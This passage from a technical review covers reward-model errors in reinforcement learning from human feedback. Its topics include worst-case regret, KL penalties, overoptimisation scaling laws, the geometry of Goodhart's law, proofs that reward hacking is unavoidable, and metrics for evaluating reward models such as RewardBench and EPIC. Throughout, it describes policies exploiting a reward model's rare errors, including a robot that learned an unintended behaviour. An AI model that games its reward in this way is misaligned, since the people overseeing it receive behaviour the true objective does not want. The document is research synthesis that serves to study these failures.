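In this construction, the bad policy has to be rare from its first action onwards. A policy that starts normally and goes wrong later can also score highest if the reward model scores one rare step far too highly. An error of 100 on a pair that makes up a millionth of the data adds only 0.0001 to the average error, but without discounting it outweighs 100 steps of the highest true reward.

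Collecting different data may only change which bad policy the data covers poorly. Suppose the error limit is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that have no state-action pairs in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less. With enough such policies, every possible data distribution is unsafe.

The post gives the example of a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will barely cover some of these styles. Fluri and colleagues think such conditions are fairly common. For a robot, the bad policies would have to differ from one another starting with the first movement, which is easier when the robot has many possible joint commands.

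For training without a penalty, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. Writing down the list requires the true reward and complete knowledge of how actions change states, so this test can be used only in toy examples.

### Why penalising unfamiliar behaviour is not a full remedy

Penalizing the new policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the starting one, should keep the new policy where the reward model is accurate, because the reference policy's behavior tends to resemble the behavior in the training data.

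Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalty helps in a limited sense. If the data cover every pair and the reward error is small enough, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice under the true reward with the penalty included. As before, the error may have to be impractically small. For any fixed error limit and penalty, a data distribution is still unsafe if the worst possible behaviour is rare enough in it.

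In a one-step task, as in the calculation for the drawer robot, the best policy under the usual penalty gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a good action has a true reward of 1, a bad one has a true reward of 0, the reference policy takes the bad action once in a million times, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reward model scores the good action correctly but gives the bad one 2.6, the odds of the bad action are multiplied by $e^{(2.6-1)/0.1}$, or about 9 million. The trained policy then takes the bad action about 90% of the time, even though the average reward error under the reference policy is only 2.6 millionths.

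If the penalty were ten times as strong, the reward model would have to give the bad action a reward of 17 for the same result, but the average error would still be only 17 in a million. Making the bad action rarer doesn't help either. If it becomes 1,000 times rarer, an error on it counts 1,000 times less towards the average, but the reward needed to overcome the penalty grows by only $\beta \ln 1000$, or 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

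A reference policy that never takes the bad action would block it completely, much as pessimistic offline algorithms keep a policy close to the recorded data. But a policy network that samples its actions usually gives every action at least a tiny probability.

How well a penalty works also depends on how the errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the learned reward into the true value and an error. They compare *light-tailed* errors, which are very rarely extreme, with *heavy-tailed* errors, which are extreme more often. They measure distance from the reference policy $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_0)]$, a one-directional version of the measure that Tien and colleagues used for distribution shift.

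Suppose the reference policy's learned return has a heavy tail, exceeding any large number $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. It then exceeds a million once in a trillion attempts. A new policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 attempts raises the average learned return by about 10, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is below 0.0002. Its true return can stay about the same because it behaves as before in almost every attempt. If the learned return instead had a light tail, such as that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

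Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. This is consistent with the result of Fluri and colleagues, whose reward models violate independence by having a large error specifically on behaviour with a low true value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

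The study also examined the scores of two language reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for text with extreme scores found none high enough to exploit a weak penalty. The study did not test robots' reward models, which may behave differently.

### Comparisons do not close the gap

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so developers measure their error on comparisons too. Fluri and colleagues show that for many common training losses, a reward model with a small error per step has a small loss. The reward models in their counterexamples would therefore do well on comparisons, so the negative results also apply to error measured that way.

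In the one-step example, a test set of 10,000 pairs of actions drawn from the reference policy has a 2% chance of including the bad action.

Fluri and colleagues also prove a version for the standard way of training language models, which uses Bradley–Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. It covers tasks where a policy gives one answer to each prompt. The training data are unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a low enough probability to some bad answer. They expect this condition to hold for real language models, which spread a small share of their probability over an enormous number of possible answers.

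The argument does not establish the positive guarantee for reward models trained on comparisons. Such a model can have a low loss on comparisons and still have a large error per step, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change comparisons between segments of equal length.

All of these negative results describe the worst case. They show that a harmful reward model with a low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. The post notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. It calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Tien and colleagues found failures in ordinary training runs, so the danger is more than hypothetical, but the theory gives no estimate of how common such failures are.

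### How the true score changes during optimisation

The theory assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. In practice, training approaches that policy gradually, and the harm may appear only late in training. The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score, which served as the true reward.

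They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

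The starting policy has a score of 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly that gain shrinks (this $\beta$ is not a penalty strength). Both coefficients depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score has risen by 1.25 at its peak, which is at $d = 2.5$, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

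The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

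Random errors alone would not explain the decline. If the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of learned score brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

points of true score. If the true scores vary three times as much as the noise, 75% of each gain is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

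Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning formula to predict the effect of new comparisons. If developers split the distance into $k$ equal rounds and retrain the reward model in each, the final score rises by $\beta d \log k$. With the made-up coefficients and a distance of 10, four rounds would raise the score from 5.4 to 8.2. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

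### Later revisions of the curves

The reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's judgements, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

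$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. A small $K$ limits the gain because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. The number of comparisons, $M$, also limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ random draws is only moderately better than average. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), this data limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

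To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they trained, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. A curve based on $\log M$ did nearly as well, so the evidence that gains grow slowly with data is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

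The result suggests that developers should let a policy move further from its starting point as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to $\log M$. It describes the height of the true score's peak but not how far the score falls beyond it. The theory also assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the data, but people train reward models to generalise to such answers. The experiment used no human labels and reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy.

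None of these curves comes from a robot. They also don't measure the difference between a gold model and a person, so they can't show the harm from labels that misstate what people want.

### Why the true return can turn downwards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation that does not depend on language models or gaps in the data. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

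They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards:

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat sides and corners, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the learned reward. If the angle between the learned and true rewards is less than 90°, both returns rise at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can't continue straight ahead, so it moves along that side. The learned return keeps rising, but the true return may fall.

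In a simplified example, the toast robot plates $x$ slices a minute and tosses $y$ slices in the air. The true reward is $x - y/2$ because tossing damages the toast, but the learned reward is $x + y$. The angle between these two rewards is about 72°. The robot has time to plate at most 1.5 slices a minute, and a toss takes half as long as plating a slice, so $x + y/2$ can't exceed 1.5.

| Stage of training | Slices plated | Slices tossed | Learned reward | True reward |
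|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot runs out of time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

At first the robot has time to spare, so training increases plating and tossing equally. Once the minute is full, the robot can raise its learned reward only by giving up one plated slice for two tosses. This trade lowers the true reward, even though the reward model has not changed and the robot has not reached states that the data missed.

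A true reward closer to the learned one might have kept rising along the same side. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true return falls in small simulated tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They mixed each true reward with a random one in varying proportions and trained policies on the mixtures. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return fell at some point as they increased optimisation. Real reward models' errors come from data and labels instead of random mixing, so this figure is not an estimate for them.

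### A rule for stopping early

The same geometry yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most $\theta$. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which the next step satisfies

$$\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert \hat r \rVert$$

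The left side is the gain in learned return per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, $\lVert \hat r \rVert$ is the length of the learned reward vector, counting only the part that can affect how policies rank. A low gain per unit of change means the policy is moving along a side at a steep angle to the learned reward, so the return under some true reward within the angle $\theta$ would fall.

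In the toast example, the limit is $\sin(72°) \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.34$. The learned reward gains 1.41 per unit of change before the robot runs out of time and 0.45 afterwards. The rule therefore stops training when the robot plates one slice and tosses one, the point on this path where the true reward is highest. If the developer knew the angle was at most 18°, the limit would be 0.44 and training could safely continue.

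In the simulated tasks, the rule prevented every fall in true return. But it often stopped too soon, because it is designed to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle, including ones much less favourable than the actual one. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task.

The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle, and its protection may fail completely if the real angle is larger. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgement. For a robot, both the angle and how often a policy visits every state are hard to estimate.

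Some researchers expect much worse outcomes from extremely capable optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed reward on outcomes. It defines a catastrophe by comparison with a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Such a policy achieves little but also does little damage, as when an untrained humanoid robot falls over, whereas a very capable agent with the wrong reward can do far worse.

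Marklund and colleagues argue that under certain conditions, avoiding this outcome would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons provide at most 10,000. They also conclude that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results, which resembles the peak in the overoptimisation curves. Their conclusion depends on an agent far more capable than the robots in current experiments.

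### When reward hacking is unavoidable

A developer might hope to find a reward that is simpler than the true one but never misleads training. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. By their definition, two rewards $r$ and $\hat r$ are *hackable* if some pair of available policies satisfies

$$J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat r}(\pi') > J_{\hat r}(\pi)$$

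Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the learned return and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are available, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives this from a more general theorem, which covers errors in an agent's model of its environment as well as errors in its reward. Hacking is unavoidable under three conditions:

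- Neither reward gives all the available policies the same return.
- The two rewards do not rank the policies identically.
- The available policies include an *open set*, which means that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another available policy.

If a small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change are a hackable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the proof shows that the rewards then rank all policies the same way.

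Restricting training to good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, and to the set of those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. It does not automatically apply to a policy network with far fewer parameters than the task has action probabilities, which may be unable to make every small change to those probabilities independently.

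Skalse and colleagues proved that when a developer instead chooses from a finite list, such as 20 saved versions of a policy, every true reward has a different, unhackable reward that does not give every policy the same return. The 2026 paper corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, the return can only rise, fall or stay constant from one end to the other, so two rewards cannot partly disagree about how the policies rank.

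A choice between three actions shows how randomness makes the difference:

| Action | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

If the robot must always take the same action, these rewards are unhackable. The learned reward is the same for A and B, but it never ranks a worse action above a better one. If the robot can choose at random, the rewards are hackable, because a policy that takes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a lower true return than B (1.8 against 2) but a higher learned return (1.4 against 1).

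Yet a robot that fully maximises the learned reward in this example takes action C, which is also best under the true reward, so its regret is zero. The theorem counts any reversal, however small, and does not show whether training will end at a bad policy. That depends on which policies training can reach and how the reward model scores them.

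## Which measurements predict the policy a reward model will produce?

Choosing between reward models by training a policy on each requires a full training run per model, and the result depends on more than the reward. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out that exploration, the policy's architecture, how attempts are reset and the environment all affect the outcome, so a better policy does not by itself prove that the reward was more faithful. Testing the reward model directly takes less work, but it helps only if the results predict what training will produce.

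### How well accuracy predicts regret

In the 100-behaviour example, a model with 98% accuracy led to the worst possible policy, but that example was deliberately extreme. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy relates to the resulting policy in practice, using language models. They trained ten reward models from the same starting network, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

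For each pair, they measured how often the copy agreed with the true reward on comparisons from RewardBench, a public test set. They also measured how much of the achievable improvement a policy gained from the copy:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the copy and the true reward with identical settings. A value of 0.6 means that optimising the copy misses 40% of the achievable gain.

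Accuracy predicted this value moderately well. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The ten models differed only in how many labels were wrong. Reward models in real use also differ in data, size and architecture, which could make accuracy a poorer guide.

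The choice of test comparisons mattered too. The most predictive comparisons for best-of-n sampling paired a middling answer with a poor one, whereas those for PPO paired a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers. If robots are similar, a test set full of competent attempts paired with clumsy ones, like the one Tien and colleagues used, is a poor measure of the reward model's accuracy on the comparisons that matter late in training.

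Other changes to the test made less difference. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with policy quality from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, correlated only weakly with policy quality (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

Wen and colleagues also tested whether random noise could explain the link between accuracy and overoptimisation. If the learned score were the true score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, accuracy would determine how much of each gain in learned score is real. The real share would be half at 75% accuracy and three quarters at 83%. Several of their reward models were far from this relationship. With one model as the true reward, the true score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stricter.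 With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every copy, including copies about as accurate as those in the first case.

### When a benchmark score carries over to training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test for the reward models of language models. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

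The benchmark scores predicted performance in best-of-n selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87.

Reinforcement learning was less predictable. The researchers used PPO to train one language model separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. The average was 54.1 before training, and reward models with benchmark scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 all raised it to about 60. The benchmark was therefore useful for identifying poor reward models but not for ranking the decent ones.

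Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. These came from a different lineage than the policy, meaning they were trained from a different version of the base language model. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used for PPO also did worse, though lineage had the larger effect. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

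It is unclear what this means for robots, because the vision-language model that scores a robot often has no common ancestor with the robot's policy, and these experiments do not show whether that matters.

A test that resembles the intended use may predict better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), both answers to a question are good in general, but only one suits the user. Scores on this test predicted results after best-of-n sampling and PPO better than scores on earlier tests of personal preference did. But the same user criteria shaped both the test and the grading of the final answers, which explains some of the closer match.

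### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Suppose the toast robot's policy slides the spatula cleanly half the time and clumsily the other half. One reward model gives a clean slide 1, a clumsy slide 0 and a dropped slice −1. Another gives them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both models rank every pair correctly. But policy-gradient training makes actions more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average, so it changes this policy 50 times more slowly with the second model, where the gap between clean and clumsy slides is 0.02 instead of 1. The second model's large gap between sliding and dropping doesn't speed up training, because the robot no longer drops toast.

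Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect for language models. They measure how well a reward model separates the outputs that a policy currently produces by the *reward variance*:

$$\text{Var}_{\pi}(\hat r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent outputs of the policy $\pi$ for the same prompt. In the toast example, the variance is 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.0001 with the second. Variances are comparable only if the reward models use the same scale, because doubling every reward quadruples the variance.

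Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the variance of the reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. A reward model can rank every output correctly and still produce rewards with variance arbitrarily close to zero, so high accuracy doesn't prevent slow training. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking.

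They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They also built an artificial one that kept the true ranking but made the scores closer together. The table shows four of these and the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
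|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from other models' answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true score much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true one. With longer training, the true score levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell.

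After one pass of training, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation for accuracy was negative partly because the experiment covered only a handful of rewards, including one made to be accurate but slow to learn from. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with progress.

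High variance does not guarantee a good policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance for every policy raised that model's own score the most, but because its accuracy was low, the true score did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, so no single ranking of reward models could have been right for all of them.

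Lee and colleagues found that simulated robots learned faster from rewards for partial progress than from a reward only for success, and that it hardly mattered whether progress was scored in steps or continuously. A success-only reward gives every failed attempt the same score, so the reward has very low variance for a policy that nearly always fails. Liang and colleagues report the average gap between a reward model's scores for successful and failed attempts, which is also a measure of separation. Neither study tested whether reward variance predicts how fast a robot learns.

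### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on policy-gradient training instead:

| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad output |
| A bad output, more likely than the best one, gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
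| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless it is the best output |
| An output that the policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre output, more likely than the best one, gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The beneficial case is the least intuitive. Shang and colleagues illustrate it with a best output worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and others worth −1. In the simplest version of their theory, training changes the policy's preference for an output $y$ at the rate

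$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose the policy starts by producing the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% of the time and worthless ones otherwise. The average true reward is −0.44, so the rate is 0.014 for the best output and 0.37 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output gains 26 times as fast because the policy tries it so much more often. Once the policy produces little else, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output has both a tiny probability and a small advantage.

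Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. The average falls to −0.98, and the rates become 0.020 for the best output and −0.006 for the mediocre one, so the policy moves directly towards the best output. The reward model is less accurate because it no longer distinguishes mediocre outputs from worthless ones, but training is faster. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output starts out rare enough.

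Shang and colleagues' claim that errors on rare outputs are benign is compatible with Fluri and colleagues' worst cases, which depend on such errors, because the two results assume different amounts of training. Shang and colleagues consider a fixed training time and errors of limited size, and their proof requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. Their proofs also cover only tasks with a single choice, whereas a robot makes a long series of choices. Fluri and colleagues assume that training continues until it finds the policy with the highest learned reward. In practice, the feeding robot trained long enough to find its way behind the head.

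In a related experiment on partial credit, Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, but the model learned both when it was rewarded only for following both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

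*Harm-aware accuracy*, a measure based on the same reasoning, ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training will not favour those answers. Calculating it requires sampling outputs from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run. Shang and colleagues tested it on four small language models, each trained with 13 reward models. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

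Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues similarly found that accuracy predicted the results of PPO less well as they rewrote more of their test prompts.

Evidence is mixed on whether reward models should be tested on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with low accuracy on those answers trained the policy poorly, even if they did well on other models' answers. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's answers. Their reward models had all learned from the same data with different amounts of noise, so a model that was more accurate on the policy's answers was probably more accurate on other answers too. For a robot, the closest equivalent is to test the reward model on new comparisons between the current policy's attempts at the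 task.

### Comparing two reward functions with EPIC

When the true reward is available, as in simulation, researchers can compare it directly with the learned one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed a distance for this, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Tien and colleagues used EPIC to measure their learned rewards.

Gleave and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with judging a reward by the policy it produces. A good reward can look bad because policy training failed. The policy can also behave well despite a bad reward. For example, if a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the reward model ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The mistake appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent picks C instead of B.

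EPIC has to ignore differences that never change the best policy. Multiplying every reward by a positive number is one. Another is *potential shaping*, which adds a term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives each state a value, which is in effect added to the agent's reward when it enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. If an attempt never ends, these changes all cancel except for the value of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

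EPIC first removes any shaping. It replaces each reward with

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random from chosen distributions. A small example shows the effect. A slice of toast is either on the tray or on the plate, and the reward is 1 for each step that ends with it on the plate. The shaped version adds a potential of 10 for the plate, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and both states equally likely.

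| Movement of the toast | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the tray | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tray to plate | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Plate to tray | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Stays on the plate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two rewards look very different but become identical. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards and turns it into a distance:

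$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward. Such a constant can do harm in tasks that end at a goal, and a researcher who calculates EPIC from the steps before the goal would miss that harm.

### How EPIC depends on the chosen data

The correlation is an average over a *coverage distribution*, a collection of state changes that the researcher chooses. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other is at most

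$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert r\rVert\, D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\lVert r \rVert$ is the size of the true reward and $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution underrepresents what the best policies do. If a movement makes up 1% of a policy's behaviour at some moment but only a millionth of the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 10,000 and the guarantee is nearly useless. Fluri and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness.

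A distance between reward functions is *sound* if a small distance guarantees that regret is small relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound. EPIC's bound on regret depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even when policies have similar returns.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point must travel around a wall to a goal. They compared rewards learned in several ways from scripted data, and one reward, Mirage, that they designed to make EPIC misleading. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except at a remote spot, which it scored above the goal. The table shows each learned or designed reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the average true return of policies trained on that reward.

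| Reward | Random movement | Expert movement | Mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
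| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Learned rewards with a small distance produced good policies, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. However, Mirage had the smallest distance of all the imperfect rewards when measured on either random or expert movement, but it still led to one of the worst policies. Random movement rarely reached the remote spot, and the expert had no reason to go there. Mixing the two kinds of movement exposed the error because the expert's actions carried the point around the wall and the random actions then moved it off the expert's path.

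EPIC is quick to calculate. For a set of hand-written rewards in a simpler task, it took less than two hours and an approximate version took 17 seconds, while an alternative distance took 31 hours.

The averages in the first step also cause a problem for learned rewards. They combine states at random, so they include impossible changes, such as toast that jumps from the tray to the plate in one step. The reward model was not trained on anything like these changes, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the model's scores for them can be inaccurate. The paper's alternative uses only changes that can happen, which requires knowing how the environment responds to actions.

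### Ranking policies without training on the reward

Outside simulation there is no true reward to compare a learned reward with, so one option is to check whether the learned reward ranks recorded attempts correctly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with a measure called TAC, because training policies in its environments would take a lot of resources. The paper argues that TAC tests how a reward ranks all attempts, not only the highest-scoring ones. This helps in judging the reward in general but is a drawback for predicting the trained policy, because training depends most on what scores highest.

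Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), check instead whether a reward ranks whole policies correctly. They need pairs of attempts with the same starting state, where the better attempt comes from an expert and the worse one from a weaker policy. The method has four steps:

1. It estimates from the expert's attempts a value $Q_E(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting like the expert.
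2. It trains a first policy, $\pi_1$, to copy the weaker attempts.
3. It improves this policy repeatedly by making actions with a high expert value more likely, $\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_E(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ controls the size of each improvement.
4. It runs a selection of these policies, scores their attempts with the reward model, and calculates the Spearman correlation between the resulting ranking and the known order.

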